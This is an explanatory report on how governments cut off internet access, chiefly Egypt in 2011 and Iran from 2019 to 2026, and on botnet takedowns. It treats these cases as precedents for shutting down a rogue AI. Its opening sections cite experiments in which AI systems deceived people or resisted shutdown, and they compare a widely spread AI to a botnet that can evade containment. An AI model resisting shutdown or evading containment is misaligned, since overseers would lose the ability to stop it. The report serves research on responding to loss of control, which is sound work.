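# Government internet shutdowns and botnet takedowns as precedents for disabling digital infrastructure

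## How networks can be disconnected, and how to judge the result

An internet shutdown is a government-ordered loss of internet access for a population or an area. A botnet takedown is an operation by police, companies or both to break up a botnet, a set of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. Shutdowns affect the general public and takedowns target criminals, but both are attempts to switch off computing that runs on many machines in many places, against the will of the people who use it. The survey of censorship techniques from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, includes cases as far back as 2007, when Myanmar's junta disconnected the network to help put down a rebellion. Past shutdowns and takedowns can be judged by how quickly the machines were cut off, how many were cut off, who else was harmed, and how soon the target was running again.

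AI safety researchers now also have reason to study how networks can be disconnected. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown, and observes that the literature deals almost entirely with preventing a loss of control rather than responding to one. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American policy research organisation RAND, participants played a National Security Council committee that had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, even considers shutting down the entire internet.

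How hard it would be to shut down an AI depends greatly on where it is running. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI that runs only in data centers, the buildings where companies keep their servers, is technically fairly straightforward, but it is unclear whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. An AI in a data center is roughly like a customer of a hosting company, while one on thousands of home computers is roughly like a botnet. Authorities have acted against both hosting companies and botnets many times, so the details of those cases are relevant here.

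### How a packet gets to a machine

Data crosses the internet in packets, small chunks that each carry the numerical address of their destination. When someone opens the website example.org on a phone, the phone sends packets by radio to a cell tower, which passes them into the mobile operator's network. A laptop at home would use a cable or a phone line to reach an internet provider's network. This first link is the most local place to cut the connection. An official can have a single tower switched off, or order the operator to stop carrying mobile data but leave voice calls working. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), written for the digital rights group Access Now, describes reports from Borneo in May 2013 that authorities had powered off the towers around key polling stations during an election. In Syria, early in the Arab Spring, authorities often cut the electricity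 to areas where people were about to protest, which also took down the network.

Next, the phone needs to turn a name such as example.org into a numerical address. It normally does this by querying a Domain Name System (DNS) server run by its provider. A government can order providers to return a wrong address or none, but users can get around this by choosing a DNS server abroad. Turkey used this method against Twitter and YouTube in March 2014, and Twitter became more popular, according to the IETF survey. Turkish providers then blocked the numerical addresses as well, and eventually hijacked queries to foreign DNS servers.

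A packet that has an address still needs a route. The internet is made up of autonomous systems, which are networks that each have one operator, such as an internet provider, and exchange traffic with others. Each network announces the blocks of addresses, called prefixes, that other networks can reach through it. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues give 132.239.0.0/17 as an example in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*. The "/17" means that all the addresses in the block share the first 17 of their 32 binary digits. The other 15 digits vary, which gives 2^15, or 32,768, addresses, from 132.239.0.0 to 132.239.127.255.

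These announcements travel by BGP, the Border Gateway Protocol. Each network sends them to its neighbours, which pass them on, and routers (the machines that forward packets) continually choose the best path from the announcements they have received. A network can also retract an announcement by sending a route withdrawal. Once the withdrawal has spread, the rest of the internet has no path to those addresses and traffic to them stops, as happened to most of Egypt's networks in 2011. Operators can get a similar result by configuring key routers to discard all traffic to or from a list of autonomous systems. Björksten points out that many routing protocols automatically look for a way around an outage, so both methods suit a whole country better than a neighbourhood.

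The packet may pass through an exchange point, a building where many networks connect, on its way from the phone's network to the server's. If the server is abroad, the packet also crosses an international gateway and perhaps an undersea cable. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned cables. At a gateway, an operator can unplug equipment or filter traffic, which means dropping packets that match some rule while leaving the routes in place. Filtering is harder to spot from outside because the route announcements look normal. A cut at the gateway does not affect traffic between two people inside the country.

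Countries differ widely in how many of these crossings they have. When Björksten wrote, a single undersea cable carried all of Tunisia's traffic, so the Tunisian government could have isolated the country very easily. Isolating a country with dozens of international links requires dozens of cuts and the cooperation of whoever owns the links.

The server at the far end usually belongs to a hosting provider, a company that rents out computers in data centers. Police can seize the machine or order the provider to disable it. The server's reply then has to travel all the way back to the user. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) lists eight ways to stop one web request. Three act on the user's device or the server, four on the network in between, and one on the DNS server. Most people who want to block something control only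 one or two of these components. A government can make arrangements with the owners of all of them, if they are inside its borders.

### How a botnet uses the same network

A botnet needs no special infrastructure. Malicious software infects a computer, typically without the owner noticing, and the infected computer (a bot) contacts a command server, which the operator uses to send instructions. These might tell the bot to send spam or to flood a website with traffic until it goes offline. In the simplest design, the bots find the command server by looking up a domain name, and the server runs in space rented from a hosting provider. Most of the traffic looks much like that of the provider's other customers.

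A government that wants its population offline cuts access at the network operators and gateways it controls. That doesn't work well against a botnet, because the bots may sit on thousands of networks in a hundred countries. Defenders therefore target the botnet's central infrastructure. They get the hosting provider to disconnect the command server, or they get the registry, the organisation that keeps the master list of domain names, to hand over the domain. Defenders can then redirect the infected machines to a sinkhole, a server they run themselves, so that the botnet's operator loses control of them.

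Some botnet operators resist takedowns by renting servers from bulletproof hosting firms, which knowingly ignore complaints about criminal use. Others build peer-to-peer botnets, in which the bots pass instructions to one another, so there is no central server to seize.

### Four measures

The speed of a shutdown depends on both preparation time, spent getting ready for the cut, and execution time, which runs from the order to the effect. Severing a cable works at once. Routing changes take time to spread through the network, and Björksten notes that they take time again when the government restores the routes. A nationwide filtering system can drop traffic as soon as someone changes the rules, but it requires a large initial investment in design and equipment, and constant maintenance with the vendor's help.

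Completeness, the share of the target that stops working, can be hard to measure. IODA, the monitoring project behind *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, uses three signals. It compares routing announcements every five minutes, pings about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least once every ten minutes to count those that respond, and counts the addresses that send stray background traffic. These signals can disagree. In Gabon's 28-hour shutdown in January 2019, about 75 percent of the country's address space disappeared from the routing tables, so routing data gave a decent idea of the cut's extent. In Iran in 2025, the routes stayed largely in place while the traffic stopped, so the shutdown would not have shown up in routing data alone. A government can also slow connections until they are nearly useless, which lets it deny having cut anything.

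Collateral damage is harm to people and services that were not the target. Barnes and colleagues explain that it usually occurs because applications depend on shared layers such as routing and naming, so tampering with a shared layer affects everything above it. In 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route for it. The announcement leaked to the rest of the internet, and YouTube went down worldwide for hours. China once dropped all traffic to GitHub, a site where programmers worldwide store code, for three days because of a single repository. Narrower targeting would avoid some of this damage, but it tends to be more complicated and easier to get around.

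It can be hard to say which of a shutdown's harms are collateral damage, because harming the public may be the purpose. Björksten thinks the circumstances often suggest that it is. It is probably fairest to define collateral damage by the government's stated aim. If officials say they are preventing a riot, a person who can't call an ambulance is collateral damage, whatever the officials privately wanted.

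The fourth measure is resurgence, the target's return after a cut, under the same name or another. A blocked website can move to a new address or country, often in a few simple steps. Barnes and colleagues quote research that found blocking The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, had no lasting net effect on the number of people downloading from illegal sources. According to the same research, the effects of legal action against file sharing typically fade after about six months.

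In an invented example, police want to take down a botnet of 1,000 machines. They spend 90 days finding the command server and obtaining court orders, which is the preparation time. The hosting provider and the registry then act within two hours, which is the execution time. Of the 1,000 bots, 940 lose contact with the operator, so completeness is 94 percent. The other 60 have a backup address and connect to a new server. The old server also hosted the websites of 25 small businesses, and the collateral damage is that these go offline for a week. Thirty days after the takedown, the operator has built the botnet back up to 400 machines, a resurgence of 40 percent in a month. The operation would look much more successful to someone who knew only the execution time and completeness than to someone who knew the preparation time and resurgence.

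### Disconnecting, taking control and stopping

The invented police operation took away the operator's control of the 1,000 hijacked computers but left them all switched on and online. This differs from cutting a machine's connection, so that packets no longer reach it, and from stopping the machine, which means its program no longer runs because someone has cut the power, taken the hardware or removed the software.

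Suppose the 1,000 computers are all in one country, their operator is abroad, and 20 of the computers have a satellite link that the government doesn't control. The table shows the state of the computers one day after each of three actions. All the numbers are invented.

| Action | Still online | Still under the operator's control | Still running the malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government withdraws the country's routes | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |
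| Police seize the command server and its domain name | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Owners switch off 300 of the computers | 700 | 700 | 700 |

The Egyptian shutdown of 2011 came close to the case in the top row. Dainotti and colleagues studied it by looking at traffic sent to a block of mostly unused addresses. Nearly all such traffic comes from malware, attacks or faulty settings. Throughout the shutdown, packets kept arriving from Egypt, though fewer than before, that looked like they came from Conficker, a worm that scans the internet for more Windows computers to infect. Some Egyptian routes had survived, and some networks that the outside world could no longer reach could still send packets out.

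Other infected machines in Egypt seem to have belonged to a botnet. On January 31, while the country was still cut off, thousands of computers around the world began a coordinated scan of the internet. Egyptian machines joined in only after the routes came back on February 2. Dainotti and colleagues infer from the traffic patterns that these bots had lost contact with their controller and regained it once they were back online, and it's hard to think of a better explanation. The shutdown interrupted the operator's control but didn't stop the machines, and the operator got them back without having to do anything.

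The worm's random scanning needed no instructions, so cutting it off from an operator could not stop it. Taking away control only helps against a program that depends on a controller, and the AI systems that worry Gruetzemacher are by definition outside anyone's control. Authorities would have to disconnect or stop them instead. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which includes cutting networks and computing power, from neutralizing the threat, and warns that authorities who lift containment too early will be roughly back where they started.

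## Withdrawing a country's routes: Egypt in 2011

Mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak began in Egypt on January 25, 2011. The government blocked Twitter the same day and Facebook soon after. Just after midnight on January 28, Cairo time, it disconnected almost the entire country from the internet for five days. Egypt had 80 million people, about 23 million of them internet users, and no government had ever cut off so many people at once.

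The main cut took about 20 minutes, but the preparation went back almost three years. *Isolation.. The cutting of communication during the January 2011 revolution* (Ramadan, 2018), written for an Egyptian rights group, reconstructs that preparation from court papers and leaked security documents. In April 2008, textile workers in the city of Mahalla called a strike, and activists spread the call on Facebook. The interior ministry responded by setting up an "emergency room" in a telephone exchange on Ramses Street in Cairo, where security officials sat with the telecoms regulator, the phone companies and the internet providers. The officials and companies made a first trial cut that month. In October 2010 they rehearsed blocking websites and cutting service to a city, a province or all of Egypt, and found gaps in their plan for slowing down individual sites. On January 20, 2011, five days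 before the first protest, the prime minister and other senior officials met and recommended a 24-hour operations room. The interior minister, Habib al-Adly, ordered the nationwide internet cut on January 27.

### The cut and the return

Glanz and Markoff (2011), in *Egypt Leaders Found ‘Off’ Switch for Internet*, quote an industry insider who said that even major providers got less than an hour's notice of the shutdown. Dainotti and colleagues used routing records to trace the withdrawal. At 20:00 GMT on January 27 (10 p.m. in Cairo), 2,928 Egyptian prefixes were visible to the rest of the internet. The first 15 disappeared at 20:24, and 236 had gone before the main cut began at 22:12. About 2,500 more disappeared over the next 20 minutes. At 23:30, only 176 were left, or 6 percent of the original number.

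There are two accounts of how the government did it. Jim Cowie, the technology chief of Renesys, which monitored internet routing, thought that officials had phoned the providers. In Scientific American's *How Was Egypt's Internet Access Shut Off?*, he notes that the big providers dropped out one after another, about three minutes apart on average, which doesn't look like the work of an automatic system. An engineer at each company would only have had to log into the routers and change a line or two of configuration.

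Glanz and Markoff put more weight on a single building, 26 Ramses Street, where the fibre-optic links of five major network companies met. Egyptian engineers were still arguing over whether technicians there had tampered with the routing or just cut the power to the routers. HuffPost's *Data Casts Doubt on Glanz and Markoff's Egypt Kill Switch Theory* replies that each provider went down separately, and that one of them, Noor, stayed up for three more days even though it leased capacity from the larger ones. The surviving outbound traffic also suggests that at least some of the international links still had power. But Mohamed (2011), writing on a mailing list for network operators, recalled that both the physical links and BGP had been down. Dainotti and colleagues warn that the order in which routes vanished is not reliable evidence of who decided what, and when.

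The two accounts may be compatible. According to Glanz and Markoff's anonymous sources, Vodafone was extremely reluctant to shut down, and the government told the company that it would otherwise carry out the shutdown itself through the state-owned Telecom Egypt, which would take much longer to reverse. Vodafone's public statement about its mobile network, in Converge Digest's *Vodafone Restores Cell Phone Service in Egypt* (2011), is similar. The phone calls probably worked so well partly because the government had a cruder method available.

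The providers brought the routes back just as quickly. The first announcements appeared at 09:29 GMT on February 2, and more than 2,500 prefixes were back by 09:56. Traffic was close to normal about half an hour later, according to measurements by the security company Arbor Networks in CircleID's *Egyptian Government Shuts Down Most Internet and Cell Services* (2011). By then the shutdown had cost Egypt an estimated $90 million and had not stopped the protests. Mubarak resigned on February 11.

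### How researchers measured the shutdown

Dainotti and colleagues used three kinds of data, none of which would have been enough alone.

The routing records came from two public projects that collect BGP messages from internet providers around the world. The researchers counted a prefix as gone only if all of these providers lost their route to it and none regained one during the outage. They took the earliest withdrawal as the time of disconnection. The times are approximate because routers sometimes batch messages before sending them, and their clocks can disagree. A bigger weakness is that filtering doesn't appear in routing records.

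The totals also depend on which prefixes count as Egyptian. RIPE NCC's *Analysis of Egyptian Internet outage 27th January* followed 3,089 prefixes drawn from an official list of address ranges allocated to Egyptian organisations, which it acknowledges could contain some wrong entries and miss others. A separate count on CircleID, a site for internet infrastructure news, found 2,903 Egyptian networks before the cut, 327 a few hours after it and 239 by the next evening. The cut therefore removed 88 percent of the networks at first and nearly 92 percent later, compared with 94 percent in the data of Dainotti and colleagues. These are all shares of prefixes, which vary greatly in size, so they don't measure exactly how many people lost their connection.

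Active probes test whether a machine answers. A project called Ark sends packets to a random address in every block of 256 addresses and records how far they get. On a normal day, 16 to 17 percent of its probes to Egypt reached a machine that responded. Many addresses are unused, and many machines ignore probes. During the shutdown, about 1 percent did. That is roughly one in sixteen of the usual responses, close to the 6 percent of prefixes that stayed up. Every address that kept answering belonged to a prefix that its provider had not withdrawn. Ark takes about three days to probe the whole internet, so it can miss an outage of a few hours. A probe also needs a working path in both directions, so a network that can send packets but not receive them will appear dead.

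Infected computers send stray traffic to unused internet addresses. Researchers recorded this traffic with a "network telescope" at the University of California San Diego, which covers 1/256th of the internet's addresses. Packets from Egypt dropped sharply at 22:32 GMT on January 27 and were back to their usual rate by 10:00 on February 2, which closely matched the routing records. This method can detect filtering, and it works without the cooperation or knowledge of anyone in the country. However, it requires enough infected machines, and owners turn many of them off at night.

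Attacks can distort the telescope's count too. On January 26 someone flooded the website of Egypt's communications ministry with packets that carried forged return addresses. The ministry's server replied to those addresses, and some of the replies reached the telescope. Such a burst could look like a change in the country's connectivity, so the researchers had to separate these replies from other traffic. They identified the Conficker worm's scans by target port and 48-byte packet size, and could then follow those scans through the outage.

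### What stayed connected

The largest exception was Noor, which kept all 83 of its prefixes. Its customers included the stock exchange and two big banks, the National Bank of Egypt and the Commercial International Bank. Nobody outside the government knew at the time whether officials had exempted Noor or the company had ignored the order. According to Ramadan, the government moved stock market information and some other economic operations to Noor, which makes an exemption more likely.

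Activists as well as banks benefited from the exemption. One activist in the Dokki district of greater Cairo discovered that her home connection, which ran through Noor, still worked. Activists and journalists used her apartment to post reports that others phoned in, including counts of the dead. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) says that activists also used Noor from an office in Alexandria, and that the authorities later cut it off. All 83 of Noor's prefixes went offline almost simultaneously at 20:46 GMT on January 31, so the shutdown was at its most complete for only the last day and a half.

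Some other prefixes seem to have stayed up by oversight. The handful of Egyptian prefixes that used IPv6, a newer address system that was little used at the time, never went down. Dainotti and colleagues think the operators probably forgot about them. A few of the state provider's ordinary prefixes also stayed reachable through foreign carriers, and three of them answered test packets from Italy on February 1.

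Some machines in Egypt, including some infected with Conficker, could still send packets during the shutdown but not receive them. Withdrawing a network's routes does not necessarily remove its router's own path out, so packets can still leave unless someone also filters them. A user could not load a web page this way, because that requires a reply, but a program that only needed to send data would still work.

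Most cables and servers inside Egypt were still running, and Mohamed reported that his domestic BGP sessions, over which Egyptian networks exchange routes with each other, kept working throughout. The American University in Cairo could update its own website, and some people in Egypt could read it. But most Egyptians used email services hosted abroad, and many sites relied on DNS servers in other countries, so cutting Egypt off from foreign networks also disabled much of its domestic internet.

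People who had lost their provider could often still use a landline. Freedom House describes how internet companies in France and Sweden let Egyptians dial in by modem, which gave them a slow connection over an international phone call. Google and Twitter set up foreign phone numbers where callers could leave a voice message, which then appeared on Twitter. Others had satellite phones. Ahmed ElShabrawy, who ran a small internet provider in the city of Mansoura, realised that the domestic cables still worked and thought of setting up an old chat system over them, but he had never saved a copy of the software because he had assumed he could always download it. He had a driver bring $7,000 worth of satellite equipment from Cairo and was online again by the Monday evening, but he didn't dare connect his 2,000 subscribers because security officials were asking questions.

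These workarounds got news out of Egypt, and the Dokki apartment became a main source for the foreign press. They did very little for the other 20 million or so users, who had no satellite dish or list of foreign modem numbers. The shutdown disconnected almost everyone, but it was much less effective at keeping information inside the country.

### Why a few phone calls were enough

Egypt had 214 internet providers, but Freedom House says a handful of them controlled the country's bandwidth and sold connections to the rest. Telecom Egypt owned nearly all the fibre-optic cable, so even the large private companies leased their lines from the state.

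The law also favoured the government. Article 67 of the 2003 telecommunications act lets the authorities take over any operator's network in a natural disaster, a military mobilisation or "any other situations related to national security". Article 64 requires operators to install, at their own expense, the equipment that the security agencies need to use their powers. A company that refused the order would have risked its licence and probably not prevented the cut.

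The first court ruling on the order's legality came in May 2011, four months after the engineers had changed the settings and too late to prevent the shutdown. An administrative court fined Mubarak and two of his ministers 540 million Egyptian pounds over the shutdown. According to Benton Institute's *Egypt* (2011), the court also found that the three mobile operators had violated the constitution by complying without a proper warrant. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the fines in 2018 on national security grounds.

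### Could the United States be cut off the same way?

Cowie was sure that a similar shutdown could not happen in the United States. "It can't happen here," he told the Associated Press in *The day part of the Internet died* (Robertson, 2011), explaining that someone would have to call hundreds or perhaps thousands of people. He also expected American companies to resist. He told Scientific American that a provider that received such a request would pass it to its lawyers, and that injunctions and lawsuits would follow.

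In 2012, after a blackout in Syria, Cowie ranked countries by how many phone calls it would take to shut down their internet access. *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?* counts the domestic providers in each country that connect directly to a foreign provider, as seen in the global routing table.

| Providers with foreign connections | Number of countries | Risk of disconnection, according to Cowie | Examples |
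|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 61 | Severe | Syria, Libya, Tunisia |
| Fewer than 10 | 72 | Significant | Egypt, Iran, Pakistan |
| 10 to about 40 | 58 | Fairly low; a cut might take days or weeks | China, India, Mexico |
| More than 40 | About 32 | Very low | United States, Canada, Netherlands |

The ranking fits Egypt, where the government cut most connections at once but needed several days to find the last ones. It works less well as a general rule because it gives a giant provider the same weight as a tiny one. In the CircleID figures, 52 networks announced Egyptian prefixes before the cut, but the three largest announced about three quarters of the prefixes. A government that can pressure only the biggest companies might still disconnect most of the population, and Cowie accepts that closing the large providers could significantly impair a country in the top group.

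Separate providers may also share the same cables and buildings. In PBS NewsHour's *How did Egypt's government halt Internet access*, James Glanz said that traffic passes through fewer big exchanges than people think, even in the United States, and that some had wondered whether about 20 phone calls would be enough to cut access there. He called this an open question and offered no evidence for the number, so it is a weak rebuttal. But he points to the right thing to count, the smallest set of companies or sites that carries most of the traffic.

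China is a harder case for Cowie's ranking, which puts it at fairly low risk, alongside Mexico. Michael Nelson, a former White House technology adviser who appeared with Glanz, said that China had designed its networks so that it could control the international connections. Thirty providers are not much of an obstacle to a shutdown if they will all obey the same order. The number of providers indicates how many a government has to contact, but not how many will comply.

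In the American case, a lot depends on the law. Cowie said there was no standing legal authority for a shutdown, but that "anything is possible" if Congress created one along with a plan for using it. This was plausible. eWeek's *Syria Outage Sheds Light on U.S. ‘Kill Switch’ Concerns* describes a 2010 Senate bill that could have let the Department of Homeland Security shut down parts of the internet in an emergency. Cowie was very likely right that nobody could have disconnected the United States in 20 minutes in 2011. The large number of independent companies would slow down any attempt, whatever the law said, but a legislature could take away their freedom to refuse.

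Even a successful cut at the American border would not have the same effect as Egypt's shutdown. Egypt's domestic internet failed largely because it relied on servers in other countries, many of them in the United States. Those servers would still be reachable from inside the United States, and Cowie pointed out that it would be debatable whether America or everyone else had been cut off. Withdrawing the country's routes would do little to stop a service whose servers and users were both inside it.

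Libya, by contrast, had one dominant state-owned operator and two undersea cables, both of which came ashore in Tripoli. When protests spread there in February 2011, the operator withdrew 12 of the country's 13 prefixes within minutes on two consecutive nights. Dainotti and colleagues found that on the second night the routes came back after about an hour, but traffic didn't return until morning. They infer that the operator used the hour to set up a packet filter. Customers of a foreign satellite company also lost service on both nights, although its routes never changed. The researchers suspect that the government jammed the signal.

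The third outage began on March 3 and lasted nearly four days. This time Libya left every route in place and relied on filtering alone, as Iran later did on a much larger scale. A small number of packets from a few networks still reached the telescope, perhaps because the government wanted to keep some sites online.

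## Blocking traffic while routes stay up: Iran from 2019 to 2026

Iran's government has cut internet access nationwide five times since November 2019. In the first shutdown it mostly withdrew routes, as Egypt had. By 2025 it was leaving the routes up and dropping the traffic, as Libya did in its third outage. Unlike Egypt and Libya, Iran also built a domestic network meant to keep running during a shutdown and a system for letting chosen people and services through. In early 2026 IODA compared the first four shutdowns, and the fifth began on February 28.

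| Shutdown | Time to take effect | Depth | Duration | What stayed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019, fuel price protests | More than 24 hours | Nearly all foreign access | About 4.5 days | Domestic network, for most people |
| September and October 2022, protests over a death in police custody | No figure; began at 4 p.m. each day | Three mobile operators | About 100 hours over 13 days | Fixed lines |
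| June 2025, war with Israel | Several days, in phases | Traffic down by up to 97 percent | 2.5 to 4 days | Domestic network, some tools for evading the block |
| January 2026, protests over the economy | 2 hours 15 minutes | Traffic close to zero | 10 days to the first signs of return, 19 to a broad one | Very little at first |
| February to May 2026, war with the United States and Israel | Under 5 hours, most of it at once | Traffic down by more than 99 percent | 87 days | A degraded domestic network, approved users |

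The 2019 row is the least certain. IODA dates that shutdown from the evening of November 16 to the morning of November 21. *IRAN* (2026), a joint analysis published by the Iranian digital rights project Filterwatch, says it lasted about a week. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026), which draws on traffic data from the network analytics company Kentik, says almost two weeks. The estimates probably differ over when access counted as restored. The speed figure comes from a machine-generated summary, on the site Lantern, of a report by Filterwatch's parent organisation, the Miaan Group. That is weak evidence, but IODA also found that Iranian providers disconnected at very different times.

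### From routes to filters

In 2019 Iran's government withdrew the routes of some networks and blocked the traffic of others. IODA describes withdrawal as a blunt tool, because withdrawing a network's routes also cuts off any bank or ministry on it that the government would rather keep online.

In 2022 the government tried to lower that cost by cutting fewer people off for less time. From September 21 to October 3, it shut down mobile data on the three main operators from 4 p.m. until about midnight, and it repeated this on three more days in October. Home and office connections kept working. Kentik recorded more traffic on fixed lines during these shutdowns, so some people switched to them, but protesters in the street could not use them.

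The June 2025 shutdown was the first in which the routes barely changed. *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* (Cui) describes how researchers tracked it by repeatedly testing, from outside the country, a random sample of web, email and other services hosted in Iran. They found two local disruptions, then a national shutdown, then a patchy recovery. Name servers were among the first services to disappear, as were virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide the destination of a user's traffic from a censor by sending it through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere. Web and email services followed.

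Aryapour (2025), in *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout*, traces the blocking to a central gateway at the border, where equipment performed deep packet inspection, reading the contents of packets as well as their addresses. This lets an operator block one protocol and allow another. The equipment needed some preparation. Anonymous, Niere and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into an Iranian Internet Shutdown*, were measuring Iran's censorship at the time and found that blocking of QUIC, a newer protocol for web traffic, started before the shutdown and continued afterwards. They suggest that researchers could detect future shutdowns from such early changes.

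VPNs and similar tools, however, remained fairly effective at bypassing the filter in June 2025. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) credits them with keeping millions of Iranians partly connected. Very few of these tools worked in January 2026.

### The evening of January 8

Protests over the economy began on December 28, 2025. For eleven days the authorities slowed or cut connections in particular districts, such as the area around Tehran's Grand Bazaar. Phones there often showed that they were connected, but nothing would load. When the protests grew sharply on January 8, the Supreme National Security Council ordered a national shutdown, according to Filterwatch.

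Iran connects to the global internet through two gateways. A research institute runs the older one, mainly for universities. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) runs the other, which carries the vast majority of the traffic. TIC received the council's order.

At 3:12 p.m. Tehran time, TIC began to withdraw its routes for IPv6, the newer address system. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that Iran's announced IPv6 space had shrunk by 98.5 percent by 3:20. Belson's data come from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites and saw IPv6 fall from about 12 percent of Iranians' requests to 2 percent. Kentik counts bits rather than requests, and IPv6 normally makes up less than 1 percent of the traffic it measures into Iran, so most people would not have noticed.

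The main cut began at 8 p.m. and was much slower than Egypt's, which took 20 minutes. Cloudflare's traffic from Iran dropped by nearly 90 percent in the first half hour and was effectively zero by 10:15 p.m. But about 98 percent of Iran's address space in IPv4, the older system that nearly everyone uses, was still in the global routing tables.

If someone in Germany had tried to open a website hosted in Tehran that night, their provider's routers would have had a valid route to the address and forwarded the packets towards TIC's gateway, where a filter would have dropped them. The routes stayed up because TIC kept announcing them. Judged by its IPv4 announcements alone, Iran looked almost fully connected, but IODA's test packets drew only about 3 percent of the usual responses.

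BGP data did contain two clues. The IPv6 routes disappeared that afternoon, which gave anyone who recognised the sign more than four hours' warning. At 10:30 p.m., TIC dropped its links to several foreign carriers, but by then the traffic had already stopped.

Madory and Filterwatch agree that the government kept the IPv4 routes so it could use an allowlist, a list of the only users, sites or services still allowed to connect. Replies from abroad can reach an approved user in Tehran only if there is a route back. With the routes in place, the government can open or close access for one company or official by changing a rule at the gateway.

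The reason for removing IPv6 is less clear. Filterwatch thinks Iran's inspection equipment handles IPv6 badly, so the authorities pushed everyone onto IPv4, which they could monitor. This is an inference from the order of events, but it seems plausible, especially since IPv6 had still not returned when the next shutdown ended in late May.

### The domestic network

By 2012 Iran was building a domestic network that, unlike Egypt's, would not depend on servers abroad. That year Madory and the researcher Collin Anderson mapped this National Information Network from inside the country. They found Iranian networks exchanging routes to addresses that begin with 10, a range that internet standards reserve for private use, such as in homes and offices. Routers elsewhere do not carry routes to these addresses, so nobody abroad can connect to a machine that has no other address. Two machines in Iran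 can still reach each other without outside help.

The network now carries domestic messaging apps, shops, a ride-hailing service and banking portals. In October 2024 the authorities moved the banks' network to a setting called "Iran Access", which blocks users abroad. Filterwatch (2024) explains this as a defence against cyberattacks and reports that the order came from above the banks. As a side effect, the change gave the authorities practice at carrying out part of a national shutdown.

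During the shutdowns of 2019 and 2025, most Iranians could still use the domestic network. On January 8, 2026, it went down too, along with mobile phones, text messages and landlines, although a few landline calls got through. The Internet Society noted that the websites of the main local news agencies became unreachable. The "white" SIM cards that give officials and other favoured people unfiltered access also stopped working.

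There are two explanations for this. Project Ainita, a group that follows Iran's networks, told IODA's researchers that the shutdown looked rushed because it took down systems that had survived in June. Filterwatch thinks the government knowingly put containing information ahead of keeping the economy and administration running. Both are probably partly right. The government had an obvious reason to cut the phones, since protesters can organise by phone, but none to cut off its own officials, so the loss of the white SIM cards looks more like a mistake. Kentik's later data also support a rush, because almost no traffic got through in the first days of January's cut, while the February cut had many more exceptions from the start.

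Some of the domestic network seems to have kept working or returned quickly. Filterwatch describes a messaging app that ran on domestic infrastructure during the blackout and served at least hundreds of thousands of people.

### Coming back by permission

The government restored access in roughly the order that state-affiliated media had announced, under pressure from economic losses among other things.

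Text messages returned on January 15 and 16. Newsrooms and selected businesses began getting their connections back on January 16, and by the next day domestic messaging apps and shops were working again, at first for verified accounts. Google Search then returned on mobile networks, while Gmail and Google Meet remained blocked or barely usable. IODA saw this in Google's own usage figures, in which Search and Images recovered on January 18 while almost everything else stayed flat.

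Foreign access took longer to return. Cloudflare recorded short bursts of traffic on January 21 and January 25, and Filterwatch suspects that engineers were adjusting the filters. On January 27 Iranian networks began answering IODA's test packets in large numbers again.

After the January shutdown, many foreign services were blocked unless someone had approved them, whereas most websites had previously worked unless a censor blocked them. Aceto and colleagues list the approved services, which included search engines, Gmail, app stores, ChatGPT, the code-sharing site GitHub and PlayStation. WhatsApp, which had generally worked before the shutdown, was blocked. Traffic was about a quarter of its old level in the first days after the shutdown and 58.9 percent of it on February 12, by which time IODA's measures of infrastructure were nearly back to normal.

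A second kind of allowlist covered people rather than services. In a pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, merchants who wanted foreign access had to prove their identity in person, register a fixed internet address and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection. These requirements make a later cut easier because the authorities already know who uses each open connection.

### What got through

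Satellite internet was the main route that the gateway could not block. Starlink, run by the American company SpaceX, connects a user's dish to satellites, so the traffic bypasses Iranian networks. Aceto and colleagues cite an estimate that activists had smuggled about 50,000 terminals into Iran since the 2022 protests, and SpaceX reportedly made the service free there during the January shutdown.

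Fifty thousand terminals is one for every 1,800 Iranians. People shared them, and Filterwatch says they gave access to thousands of people in January. The true number may be higher, because nobody has an incentive to report an illegal connection. But even if all 50,000 had worked and each had served 20 people, they would have reached only about 1 percent of the population. People used the terminals to get videos and casualty reports out of the country, but there were far too few to make up for the cut.

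The government also jammed Starlink's signal, heavily from January 11. At times, some areas lost up to 80 percent of packets, which makes a connection almost useless. Elsewhere the jamming had little or no effect. A jammer has to transmit near the terminals it targets, so a government can cover parts of a city much more easily than a whole country. The government can also threaten terminal owners under a recent law that treats using Starlink as espionage, which carries the death penalty.

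Iran has also tried legal routes. Starlink has no licence to operate there, and since 2023 Iran has complained to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The United States and Norway share responsibility for Starlink's registration with the agency. In November 2025 one of the agency's boards strongly urged Norway to have the company disable the terminals in Iran, but the board cannot enforce its decisions, and the service continued. Iran's foreign ministry summoned the Norwegian ambassador over the dispute on October 4, 2026, according to *Iran’s War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase* (Hakamian, 2026), an article published by an Iranian opposition group. Starlink is very hard for Iran's government to switch off because the company holds no assets in the country and does not need its cables.

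Some Iranians used apps that pass messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. People downloaded one of these, Noghteha, more than 72,000 times between January 8 and 10. It works without the internet, but only where there are phones close enough to relay the message. Its makers admit that nobody has independently checked its security.

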